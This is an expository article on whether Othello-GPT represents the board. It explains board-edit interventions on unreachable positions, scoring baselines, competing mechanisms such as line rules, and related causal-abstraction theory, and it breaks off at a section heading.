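# Testing for a world model with board positions that no legal game can reach

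## A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules, a picture of the board or the winner of any game. The moves it predicts are almost always legal. Othello-GPT is a sequence model, a network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Since the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, researchers have used Othello-GPT and models based on it to study whether sequence models work out the situation behind a sequence or only learn which items tend to follow which.

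Researchers can test whether the network has a model of the board by changing its internal numbers partway through a calculation, so that they represent a different board, and then checking whether the moves it predicts are legal on that board. The most demanding version uses a board that no legal game can reach, though the rules still determine which moves it would allow. A network that had only learned which moves follow which should have little basis for predicting those moves. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, calls the Othello studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form models of the world without any instruction to do so.

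### The game and its notation

Two players share an 8-by-8 board and 64 discs, each black on one side and white on the other. Play starts with four discs on the central squares, two of each colour, with matching colours on the diagonals. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank at least one opposing disc. The player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the discs outflanked, in every direction, then flip to the player's colour.

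Discs never move or leave the board. A player must pass if they cannot outflank any discs, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither side has a move, which can happen before the board is full, and the player with more discs wins.

Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers, the reverse of ordinary Othello notation, so C4 lies directly below B4. Their starting position is also the mirror image of the official one, which makes no difference to play. Black's discs start on D4 and E5 and White's on D5 and E4, so Black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4.

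In a game that begins E3, D3, C4, Black's disc on E3 outflanks the white disc on E4, because Black already holds E5, and turns it black. White has three legal replies (D3, F3 and F5) and picks D3, which outflanks the black disc on D4 and turns it white. Black then plays C4, which turns D4 black again. D4 has changed colour twice in three moves, although it does not appear in the list of moves.

The network's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are occupied from the start. A game is a string of at most 60 of these tokens. Each token gives the square where a disc was placed, but not the disc's colour or which discs it flipped. Passes have no token either. In most games the colours alternate throughout, but after a pass the same player moves twice in a row, and nothing in the list marks this. To know whose turn it is, a reader has to work out that the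 other side had no legal move.

### Training, and how often the model errs

Li and colleagues trained versions of the network on two collections of games. The first came from two online archives of championship play, with 7,605 and 132,921 games, of which they used four fifths for training. They generated the second collection, which had 20 million games of random legal moves for training and about 3.8 million more for testing. Because the random games involve no strategy, they give much cleaner information about which moves are legal than the championship games, which show what good players choose.

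The network is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with 8 layers and a width of 512, meaning that it handles each token as a vector of 512 numbers. For every partial game it outputs a probability for each of the 60 tokens. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the move that came next in the real list,

loss = −log p(next move | all earlier moves),

averaged over positions and games. The loss is small when the network gave the actual next move a high probability. All the network's parameters start at random values, including the vectors for the tokens. That C4 and B4 are neighbours is something the network has to extract from the games, if it extracts it at all.

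Li and colleagues checked, after each move in the test games, whether the network's most probable next move was legal. The version trained on random games erred 0.01% of the time, and the version trained on championship games erred 5.17% of the time. An untrained network erred 93.29% of the time. The gap between the two trained versions has at least two plausible causes. The championship set is well over a hundred times smaller, and strong players avoid many legal moves, so their games contain less evidence that those moves are legal.

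This is a lenient measure, since one legal square out of several is enough for a perfect mark. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used a stricter one on a network of the same depth and width, again with 20 million training games. They compared the whole spread of predicted probabilities with the ideal one:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U).

Here P is the ideal distribution over next moves, Q is the network's, U gives every move the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Guessing uniformly scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. On ordinary Othello the network scored 0.995, so it does more than find one legal move per position.

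The result also doesn't depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and got illegal-move rates below 0.1% when the models were trained on the full set of random games.

### Two explanations for legal moves

One explanation is that the network has stored sequence statistics, a very large set of regularities about which moves follow which earlier moves, without representing the board. Li and colleagues call these "surface statistics". A simple example would be that D3 is often playable just after E3, and a network can store many more complicated ones. The other explanation is that the network has a world model, meaning that it internally represents the state behind the sequence, here the board, and uses that representation to make its predictions. Both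 parts of this definition matter, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

"World model" has another sense, which causes much confusion. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by acting and receiving rewards, it usually means a simulator that predicts the next state from a given state and action, and an agent can use it to plan ahead. Chawla and colleagues distinguish this from the representational sense, which they adopt. The Othello dispute concerns only the representational sense, so it doesn't require assuming that Othello-GPT tries out moves in advance.

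Even the representational sense of "world model" is hard to define. Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has no single agreed definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) tries to set criteria that experiments can test, and treats excluding trivial cases as surprisingly difficult. In Othello, for example, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a network that merely kept a copy of the list would "contain" the board in some sense, but nobody would want to call that a world model. There is also middle ground between the two explanations. Mitchell finds some evidence for world models in networks trained on narrow domains like this one, but also evidence that their abilities come from large "bags of heuristics", many partial rules that together give mostly right answers.

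Li and colleagues cite a sceptical paper, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which argues that a system trained only on form, such as text with no link to what it describes, has no way to learn meaning. In the paper's best-known example, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus may get away with a stock compliment, although it has never connected the word "coconut" or "rope" with an object. It fails when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, because a useful answer depends on knowing what the words refer to.

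Bender and Koller's second example is closer to Othello. They imagine training a network on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They concede that this is unfair and say that is the point, since the code alone leaves out what happens when it runs. A list of Othello moves is a bit like such a program. Each move is an instruction, the board is the result of carrying the instructions out, and the training data contains only the instructions. The parallel is imperfect, because in Othello the result also determines which instructions can come next. The lists therefore contain indirect evidence about the board throughout, which helps the network.

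Finding a world model in Othello-GPT would refute the claim that next-item prediction yields only correlations between items, but much of Bender and Koller's case about human language would still stand. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends, and they allow that a system might learn abstract sentence structure from form alone. A board inferred from moves could well count as structure of that kind.

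The idea of studying the question with a board game came from chess. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on games written as pairs of squares, so that "f1b5" moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. With this notation, a tester can give the network a partial game and only the first half of the next move, say f1, and the network then predicts a destination for the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop, predicting g1 suggests that the network has the wrong piece on f1, since bishops can't move sideways. Predicting g2 when a pawn of the same colour stands there suggests that the network has lost track of the pawn.

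With 15,000 training games, the network's top prediction was a legal square 74.0% of the time. With 200,000 games, this rose to 97.7%, on positions 51 to 100 moves deep that the training games did not contain. The network was worse at finding all the legal squares. When Toshniwal and colleagues took as many of its top predictions as there were legal destinations, 85.6% were legal. They attributed this to the training data, which consisted of real games in which people make sensible moves and ignore many legal ones. The random Othello games avoid this problem.

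However, all of this evidence comes from the network's outputs, and rich enough sequence statistics could in principle produce the same outputs. Li and colleagues investigated this question using Othello because its rules and board are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

Researchers still use chess for related purposes. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, trains networks to output the complete game state after every move. Because the correct board is part of the training signal, the benchmark measures how well a given architecture can track a state. Othello-GPT bears on a different question, which is whether a network comes to track the state without ever being trained to output it.

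### Removing a quarter of the games

The simplest version of the statistical explanation is that Othello-GPT memorised whole games and looks up the continuation. This is not very likely for late positions, because estimates of the size of Othello's game tree run up to about 10^58, and the training set had 20 million games. But a lookup table could do well on early positions, because there are few enough openings that 20 million random games will cover the first few moves thoroughly.

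Li and colleagues tested this by building a new training set, also of 20 million games, that left out every game opening with C5. Since Black's four first moves are equivalent by symmetry, this removes exactly a quarter of the game tree. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on sequences it had never seen. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A test game that opens with C5 differs from every training game at its first token, so the network could not predict even the second move by looking up a stored transcript.

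That rules out memorised transcripts, but it is much weaker evidence against subtler statistics, because the missing games are more like the remaining ones than they appear. For example, Black can open with C5, White can answer C6 and Black can then play D6, or Black can play D6 first and C5 third. Both orders are legal and end in the same position, with black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white ones on C6 and E4. The filter removed the first order from the training set and kept the second. A network that relied mostly on which squares had been played, and little on their order, would generalise from one to the other without representing a disc's colour.

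Li and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in a footnote, explaining that they aimed to rule out memorisation of the input, which consists of moves rather than boards. The token C5 also remains common in the filtered games as a later move, so the network can still learn whatever correlations link it with neighbouring squares. The experiment shows that the network generalises, but the rate of illegal moves, however low, cannot show what the network uses to do so.

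### Reading and changing the network's internal state

Answering it means looking at the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The network computes them again for every list of moves, while its parameters stay fixed after training.

In Othello-GPT, which is a transformer, each token in the list starts as a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer in turn reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. At any place in the list, a layer can use earlier places but not later ones. The running vector at one place is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares it to computer memory that the layers read from and write to. After the eighth layer, the network turns the vector at the latest move into probabilities for the next move. So if Othello-GPT represents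 the board anywhere, it should be possible to find it in the residual stream.

A probe is a small, separate classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. For Othello, the property might be whether E6 is empty, black or white. The researcher computes the true answers from the rules, trains the probe on many pairs of activations and answers, and then tests it on new positions. Othello-GPT does not change and is not given the answers. Li and colleagues found that a suitable kind of probe could read nearly every square correctly.

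Even when a probe recovers the board from Othello-GPT's activations, that information might be a by-product of something else and have no influence on the model's predictions. Millière and Buckner give the example of someone who throws block letters spelling a word into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it.

A board edit, also called an intervention, tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network on a real game, stops partway through the layers, and alters the activations until the probe reads a different board, say one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. The remaining layers then finish the calculation. Because the changed disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, the prediction shows which board those layers used. In the experiments of Li and colleagues,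 it was nearly always the edited one.

Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers commonly set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Probes provide evidence only for the first condition. A successful board edit provides evidence for the other two as well, since the network then makes moves that suit a board its game never produced.

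Kenneth Li illustrates this reasoning with a story in his Gradient article *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), and thanks a co-author, Martin Wattenberg, for the idea. Two friends often play Othello at home, calling out each move. A crow outside the window can hear them but cannot see the board. After many visits, it starts calling out moves of its own, which are almost always legal. The crow could be stringing together patterns from the games it has overheard, but the friends seem to have no way to tell from inside the house.

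Then one of the friends, cleaning the windowsill, finds two kinds of birdseed laid out in a grid that matches the final board of their last game. During the next game, they watch the crow nudge a seed into place after each move and look over the grid before it calls its own. Probing a model gives similar evidence. The seeds match the board, but the crow might arrange them out of habit and choose its moves some other way. To test this, one friend distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds. The crow looks back at the sill and calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

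Li concludes that the crow has a representation of the game that people can read and use to steer the crow, but makes no claim about whether it understands Othello or is intelligent. In a harsher version of the prank, the friend would leave the seeds in a pattern that no sequence of legal moves produces, so the crow could never have heard a game that led to it.

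## What makes a board impossible but still well defined

The legal moves on such a board are definite, because Othello's rule for placing a disc refers only to the current board and the player to move. How the discs got there makes no difference. Let b be a filling of the board, which marks each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white, and let p be the player to move. The legality rule is then a function L that turns the pair (b, p) into a set of squares:

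The legal moves L(b, p) for player p on board b are all the empty squares from which, in at least one of the eight directions, an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs leads to a disc of p's colour.

This function gives an answer for every filling of the board. The answer is the empty set for an empty board or one covered in black discs. If the discs are scattered at random, anyone who knows the rule can list the moves by checking each empty square.

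*The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions* (Takizawa, 2023) proves that a player never has more than 33 legal moves on a board that a game can reach, but that the maximum is 34 when unreachable boards are included. Takizawa found both limits with solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and constructed a board with 34 moves. No game can reach that board, but the usual rule still determines its legal moves.

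Chess needs more care because whether a player may castle depends partly on whether the king and rook have moved before, and the arrangement of the pieces doesn't show that.

### Reachable boards as a small part of all boards

A board b with player p to move is reachable if some legal game arrives at b with p to move. The reachable pairs (b, p) are a subset of the pairs for which L is defined. Every move in Othello-GPT's training games is made from a reachable pair.

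The player to move is part of the definition. From the mirrored starting position (D4 and E5 black, D5 and E4 white), Black can open with C5, which is illegal from the official one. The resulting board is reachable from there with White to move but not with Black to move, because White has legal replies and so may not pass. L still gives Black three moves on that board, E3, F3 and F4.

If every square could be empty, black or white, there would be 3^64 fillings, or about 3.4 × 10^30. The four central squares are never empty, so each of them has only two possible states, and the number of reachable boards can't exceed

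2^4 × 3^60 ≈ 6.8 × 10^29.

Requiring the four centre squares to be filled excludes about four fifths of all arrangements of black, white and empty squares. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the number of legal positions at roughly 10^28. If that is right, about one in 70 of the arrangements with a full centre is reachable, though the count and the ratio are both only order-of-magnitude estimates.

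### Properties that every reachable board has

An invariant is a property that the starting position has and that every legal move preserves. A board without that property is unreachable, and proving this requires no search through games.

The filled centre is the simplest invariant, since discs never leave the board. Another is that the discs are connected. A new disc must outflank at least one opposing disc, and the line it outflanks begins on a neighbouring square, so every new disc touches an older one along a side or at a corner. A chain of touching discs therefore links every disc to the centre, which makes an isolated disc in a corner impossible.

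The number of discs always equals four plus the number of moves, so as long as nobody has passed, an even number means that it is Black's turn. The number of discs of each colour is also fixed after each of the first two moves. Black's opening move always flips one disc, leaving four black discs and one white, and White's reply always flips one back, leaving three of each. From the third move on the counts can vary, because Black can then flip one disc or two, leaving five black discs and two white or six black and one white.

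The last move also constrains the board. After the flips, the new disc, the discs it outflanked and the disc at the far end of the line all have the mover's colour. So every move leaves at least three adjacent discs of that colour in a straight line, with one end outside the four central squares.

In the opening, these conditions exclude almost every arrangement of discs. There are 60 × 2^5 = 1,920 ways to fill the centre and one further square, and only four of them can arise in a game, one for each of Black's first moves. With six discs, only 12 of 113,280 arrangements are reachable. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) includes counts for a smaller 6-by-6 board, treating the four equivalent openings as one: 14 reachable positions with seven discs, 60 with eight and 314 with nine. Multiplying by four to undo the symmetry gives at most 1,256 reachable positions with nine discs, out of roughly 103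 million ways to arrange nine discs on that board with the centre filled.

Many board edits only change a disc's colour. The same squares stay occupied, so the centre is still full, the discs are still connected and their number still fits the player to move. Only the pattern of colours can make the edited board unreachable. After one or two moves, changing a disc's colour always does this, because each colour can have only one possible count at that stage. Later in the game, the colour counts alone are usually not enough to show that a board is unreachable.

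### The opening C5 with one disc changed

The example uses the same mirrored start, which reverses the official colours, with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, directly above D5. The white disc on D5 is then between black discs on C5 and E5, so it flips. White's only remaining disc is on E4, so any legal move must trap black discs between that disc and the new one. White's legal moves are C4, which flips D4, E6, which flips E5, and C6, which flips D5 along the diagonal.

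Now suppose that an edit turns D5 back to white and changes nothing else.

| Board, with White to move | Black discs | White discs | White's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| After C5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | C4, C6, E6 |
| After the edit to D5 | C5, D4, E5 | D5, E4 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

The edited board has three black discs and two white ones. No game can produce it, because every game has four black discs and one white after the first move. A legal move also leaves a straight line of at least three discs of the player's colour, but the black discs on C5, D4 and E5 don't form one. It looks as if Black placed a disc without flipping any.

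White's legal moves on this board are nevertheless easy to work out. The white disc on D5 can now serve as the far end of a line, which allows B5 (outflanking C5), D3 (outflanking D4) and F5 (outflanking E5). C4 and E6 remain legal because they rely on E4. C6 becomes illegal because D5, the disc between it and E4, is now white.

C4 and E6 are legal on both boards, so they don't show which board a network is using. The evidence comes from the four squares whose legality changes. The edit makes B5, D3 and F5 legal and C6 illegal.

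### Scoring the predictions

Let N be the number of legal moves on the edited board, here five. The top-N error takes the N squares to which the network gives the highest probabilities and compares them with the N legal ones. It adds the false positives, which are illegal squares among the top N, to the false negatives, which are legal squares missing from the top N. Both sets have N members, so each illegal square in the top N pushes out exactly one legal square. The two counts are therefore equal, and each wrong move costs 2:

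top-N error = 2 × (N − number of legal squares in the top N).

Suppose the edit to D5 has no effect and the network still predicts moves for the old board. Its three most probable moves are C4, C6 and E6. The other two squares in its top five have almost no probability, and here both are illegal on either board. That makes three false positives (C6 and the other two squares) and three false negatives (B5, D3 and F5), for an error of 6. If the top five instead contained every legal move on the edited board except F5, with C6 in its place, the error would be 2.

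The score of 6 is a null baseline, meaning the error from scoring the unedited network's predictions against the edited board's legal moves. An edit counts as evidence only if its error is clearly lower than this.

Li and colleagues also add up false positives and false negatives, but they count a square as predicted if its probability is above 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves. In random games all legal moves are equally likely, so an ideal network gives each one a probability of 1/N, and the threshold is half of that. In the example the threshold is 10%. An unedited network gives C4, C6 and E6 about a third each, and no other square passes. This leaves one false positive (C6) and three false negatives, so the null baseline is 4 instead of 6.

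With this threshold, the null baseline for an otherwise accurate network is normally the number of squares whose legality the edit changes. The exception is when the old board has at least twice as many legal moves as the new one, because then even the old board's legal moves fall below the threshold. Li and colleagues report that the edits in their benchmark change 2.12 squares on average. A network that ignored these edits would therefore make only about two errors per board, so a low error count may mean little unless it is compared with the baseline.

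The top-N error sets N to the number of legal moves, so it checks only whether the network ranks those moves above the illegal squares. The threshold is stricter in one respect, because it counts a legal move with very little probability as missing even if that move ranks above every illegal square.

Neither method works for every edit. If an edit leaves the set of legal moves unchanged, a network that responds to the edit and one that doesn't should give the same answer. If the edited board has no legal moves, N is zero and the threshold is undefined. The network also couldn't give the right answer, because its vocabulary has no token for a pass.

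### How researchers decide whether a board is reachable

A researcher can prove that a board is reachable by finding one legal game that ends on it, but proving that a board is unreachable requires ruling out every possible game, unless an invariant already excludes the board.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, did this for 1,000 test boards. They took games that their network had not seen in training, stopped each one after 20 moves and changed the colour of one disc outside the four central squares. The example above would not qualify because D5 is a central square. They rejected an edit if it left the legal moves unchanged or left no legal moves. They then searched exhaustively for a legal game that ends on exactly the edited board with the same player to move. The search found such a game for 441 boards and showed that none exists for 555.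 It reached its preset limit on the other four without an answer.

The search needs a budget because there are so many possible move orders. A board after 20 moves has 20 occupied squares outside the centre, which discs could fill in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Most of these orders break the rules early, and the search can also abandon any game that puts a disc on a square that is empty on the target board.

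The edited boards are reachable far more often than random fillings (44% against about one in 70) because each differs by a single disc from a board that occurred in a game. The same squares can also fill up in many different orders, and a different order flips different discs, so a slightly different colouring can often be reached by another game. The 44% is specific to this way of making boards. It would be zero for colour changes after one or two moves, and it could well be different after 40.

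Brodjian and colleagues also changed two discs at once, one black and one white, so that each colour kept its total. They collected 1,000 reachable and 1,000 unreachable boards of this kind, so a board with plausible colour counts can still be unreachable, at least after 20 moves of ordinary Othello. In versions of the game without flipping, however, the counts alone rule out every single-disc change.

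In the original experiment, Li and colleagues used 1,000 factual and 1,000 counterfactual cases, often called "natural" and "unnatural". Each case consists of a partial game, one square to change and the new state for that square. In their paper, they describe the counterfactual boards as ones that no legal sequence of moves can produce, but they do not explain how they chose these boards or checked that they were unreachable. The README of the accompanying code repository, likenneth's *Othello World*, also lacks this explanation, but it directs readers to a notebook where they can pick a network, a starting board and the squares to change.

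An unnatural set can be built without any search. Emptying a central square always gives an unreachable board, and so does adding a disc that touches no other. If Li and colleagues used edits like these, their unnatural boards are certainly unreachable, but quite different from boards with a single disc of the wrong colour.

The natural set may also contain unreachable boards. Brodjian and colleagues note that in the implementation they took over from Li and colleagues, a board with a flipped disc need not be reachable. If the natural cases are ordinary flips that nobody checked, a large part of the set could be unreachable, since more than half of the flips were unreachable in Brodjian and colleagues' own split. A similar error on the natural and unnatural sets would then be weaker evidence about reachability than the labels suggest, and the boards that Brodjian and colleagues sorted by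 search would make a safer comparison.

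## Why an impossible board can rule out memorised sequences

A network that relies on memorised sequences needs one that leads to the board it is given, and no legal sequence leads to an unreachable board. This is why researchers test networks on such boards. But the argument depends on several assumptions, and it rules out fewer explanations than it may appear to.

### The argument step by step

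Let h be a list of legal moves and b(h) the board it produces, including which player is to move. If L gives the legal moves on a board, the correct answer after h is L(b(h)). A network with a world model first computes the board from the earlier moves, then the legal next moves from the board. A network with only sequence statistics uses a stored function F(h) that maps earlier moves directly to next moves.

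The two can agree completely on ordinary games, because the moves determine the board and therefore L(b(h)). For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, do not treat perfect accuracy as proof of a world model. Their example is a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences. They think it is unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

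A board edit makes the activations encode a different board, B', while h stays the same. If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves in L(B'). If it uses only F(h), there is no board for the edit to change, so the predictions should stay roughly the same or become garbled.

Suppose the edit works and B' is reachable. Then some other legal move list, h', leads to B'. The activations that a probe reads as a board may be a marker for a family of similar move lists, and the edit may replace the marker for h with the marker for h'. The network would then produce the moves it associates with h'. These are legal on B', so the edit would look like a success even though the network never used a board.

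The list h' doesn't have to be in the training data for this to happen. Othello-GPT almost never makes a mistake on games it has not seen, so whatever it does with legal lists works for nearly all of them. If an edit merely swapped one legal list for another, the model's predictions would almost always be right for the new list.

With an unreachable B', there is no list to swap in. The argument then runs as follows:

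1. After the edit, the network's predictions match L(B') far better than the null baseline.
2. The edit supplied the board but not the legal moves.
3. If the predictions came from stored associations with move lists, they would be the predictions for some legal list.
4. No legal list leads to B'.
5. So the later layers computed the predictions from the encoded board.

Li and colleagues measured the match with L(B') on their unreachable boards and found an average error of 0.06, against a null baseline of 2.59. Whether the edit gave the model only the board depends on the editing method. They chose their edits with a probe trained on discs alone, so the probe has no information about legal moves beyond what the discs imply.

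The conclusion does not strictly follow from the last premise. No legal list leads to B', but some legal list may lead to another board with the same legal moves, or nearly the same ones. A network that used the nearest reachable board instead could then give the right answer by luck. This is quite possible on a single board, so one example proves little, but it is much less plausible over a thousand boards. Each edit in the benchmark changes the legality of about two squares, so a network that substituted a board one disc away would usually make an error or two. The actual average number of errors was far below that.

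The conclusion also covers only the second half of the calculation. An edit overwrites the board that the network had computed from the moves, so a success is evidence about how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, but it gives very little evidence about how the network computed the board.

### Four ways to produce legal moves

At least four mechanisms could produce legal moves, including memorising sequences and understanding the rule, and they should behave differently after an edit.

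| Mechanism | What the network stores | Edit to a reachable board | Edit to an unreachable board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of transcripts | Next moves for each list of moves | Works only if the edit calls up a stored list that leads there | Fails |
| Table of boards | Legal moves for each whole board | Works if the board occurred in training | Fails |
| Line rules | Many small rules, each about one short line of squares | Works | Works |
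| General rule | One outflanking procedure for every square and direction | Works | Works |

The crudest version of the statistical explanation is that the model stores a table of transcripts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of view to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's hypothetical machine that imitates intelligence by using an enormous table of inputs and outputs. The experiment with the missing C5 openings had already ruled out a transcript table for Othello-GPT, and unreachable boards rule it out again.

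A more interesting rival explanation is that the network uses a table of boards. It would track the discs correctly, then look up the moves it had stored for that exact position. Such a network would have a world model in the sense used here, because it represents the board and uses that representation, but it could not work out the legal moves for a new board. When an unreachable board rules out this table, the result is therefore about how the network uses its representation of the board, not whether it has one.

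### A new board made of familiar lines

The test cannot rule out a network that relies on stored rules about lines of squares. Whether a move is legal depends on the lines that run out from its square, and each line can be checked without looking at the rest of the board, so these rules also work on impossible boards. A typical rule would be that White can play D3 if D3 is empty, D4 is black and D5 is white. A network could store many of these rules without representing outflanking in general.

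On the unreachable board from the C5 example, Black has discs on C5, D4 and E5, White has discs on D5 and E4, and it is White's turn. White has five legal moves, and every line that makes one of them legal also occurs on White's turn in ordinary games of at most three moves.

| White's move | Line that makes it legal | Ordinary game in which White meets the same line |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | D4 black, E4 white | C5 |
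| E6 | E5 black, E4 white | C5 |
| D3 | D4 black, D5 white | E3 |
| F5 | E5 black, D5 white | E3 |
| B5 | C5 black, D5 white | C5, C6, C7 |

The same is true of C6, which the edit makes illegal. White can no longer capture along its diagonal because the neighbouring disc on D5 is already White's, as it is after the opening E3. White can't capture along its row because there is no disc beyond the black one on C5, as is the case after the opening C5. These situations all occur in legal games, and the board is new only in how it combines them.

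There are also only 960 line rules, an average of 16 per square, counting every playable square, every direction and every possible number of outflanked discs. A square is legal exactly when it is empty and at least one of its lines is complete. A network with all 960 rules would therefore give the right answer on every possible board, reachable or not. The shorter lines appear many times in 20 million random games.

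No edited board can distinguish a complete set of line rules from a general rule, because the two compute the same function. They would give different answers on some boards if the set lacked some rules, or if training had never included some line. A researcher could try to build a board around a line that no training game contains, but 20 million random games may leave out few short lines. A researcher could instead look for the rules inside the network, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does with individual neurons.

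Line rules are different from sequence statistics because they take discs as their input. An edit that recolours D5 should not affect rules that refer only to the moves. A network made of line rules still represents the board and uses it, so the test supports a world model whether the network uses line rules or a more general rule. The test leaves open whether the network applies anything as general as the rule in an Othello manual.

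### How much unreachability adds

Most reachable test boards are also new to the network. Twenty million games of at most 60 moves contain at most 1.2 billion positions. If Othello has about 10^28 legal positions, the training games covered no more than one in 8 × 10^18 of them. A table of the training boards would therefore fail on almost any reachable mid-game board. Using an unreachable board removes the small remaining chance that the test board appeared in training.

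The training games will have covered nearly every board reachable in the first few moves, so an edit to one of those boards tests almost nothing. An unreachable board avoids this problem, because even a network trained on every legal game of Othello would never have seen it. This is certain whatever the number of possible positions or the size of the training set.

Unreachable boards are probably useful mainly because no legal move list leads to them, and less because they are novel. Without such a list, the network can't owe its success to its accuracy on legal games. A reachable board always has a legal move list, which the network very likely handles correctly. If edits worked by swapping move lists, they should therefore work better on reachable boards. On ordinary Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found that each of their editing methods worked about equally well on both kinds of board.

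Using an unreachable board does almost nothing to rule out line rules, because it can contain as many familiar lines as a reachable one. In The Gradient, Kenneth Li compares the test to Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order and players face positions that normal chess can't produce. The comparison also illustrates the test's limitation, since shuffling the pieces makes memorised openings useless, but a strong player will still recognise many familiar pins and forks.

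### Edits as changes to a simpler causal model

The board edit is an example of a more general method. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out a mathematical theory in *Causal Abstraction* of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a complicated system such as a neural network. They describe both the algorithm and the system as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a mechanism that determines its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism and setting its value by hand.

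Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, which is either "same" or "different". A simple algorithm would check whether each pair matches and compare the two answers. If a network implements this algorithm, something in its activations must correspond to whether the second pair matches. Switching that from yes to no should reverse the network's final answer, just as it does in the algorithm.

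The simple model for Othello has three variables in a row: the moves, the board and the legal moves. Setting the board to B' makes the outcome L(B'), whatever the moves were. The network counts as an implementation of this model if, for every permitted edit,

translation of (edited network's result) = result of (simple model with the matching edit).

The probe translates activations into boards, and scoring the predictions against L(B') checks the equation one case at a time. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation in every case, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the proportion of cases in which the two sides agree.

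Much of this work uses interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had on some other real input. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such edits stay within the values that actual inputs produce, whereas the most general definition of abstraction also allows edits outside them. Whether an unreachable board falls within those values depends on the choice of variables. No real game can produce the value B' if the whole board is one variable, but if each square is a separate variable, every square's value can come from a real game. A researcher could create the unreachable board in the example by taking the white disc on D5 from a game that opened E3 and putting it into a game that opened C5.

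An unreachable board tests whether the network stores the board's squares separately enough for a researcher to recombine them. If the network stored each board as a single unit, the recombined board would not correspond to anything stored in the network.

Millière and Buckner describe a similar mixture in a language model, which Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas studied in 2021. The model had learned from short texts about pouring liquids between beakers. The researchers took its activations for a text about draining one beaker and replaced the part for a second beaker with activations from a text about draining the second. The combination matched no real text. The model's continuations then fitted two empty beakers more often than when it was given either text alone, though not always.

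The theory needs limits on the translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that lax limits would let researchers attribute too many representations to a system. In Othello, a very powerful probe could itself do some of the calculation needed to work out the board, and the researcher would then wrongly credit that calculation to the network.

### A theorem about robust agents

A mathematical result also links coping with unfamiliar conditions to having a causal model. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables influence one another. They change the environment through local interventions, which each alter one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value.

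They prove that if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof covers almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment and the decision doesn't alter the variables that determine success. Prediction tasks generally meet the second condition.

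Richens and Everitt mention a related finding, that Othello-GPT's predictions followed the edits even when the edits put the board outside the training distribution. They describe this as "much like a causal model".

The theorem doesn't establish this for Othello-GPT, however. It requires good decisions under all mixtures of local changes to all the variables, while Li and colleagues tried 2,000 edits of one square each. Richens and Everitt change the environment and let the agent respond, whereas a board edit puts the new board directly into the network. Finally, their result concerns the information in the agent's decisions, not the mechanism that produces them, so an enormous table with the right decision for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem makes it less surprising that a robust network has a model of its environment, but researchers can't use it to determine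 which of the four mechanisms the network uses.

### From a board in use to "understanding"

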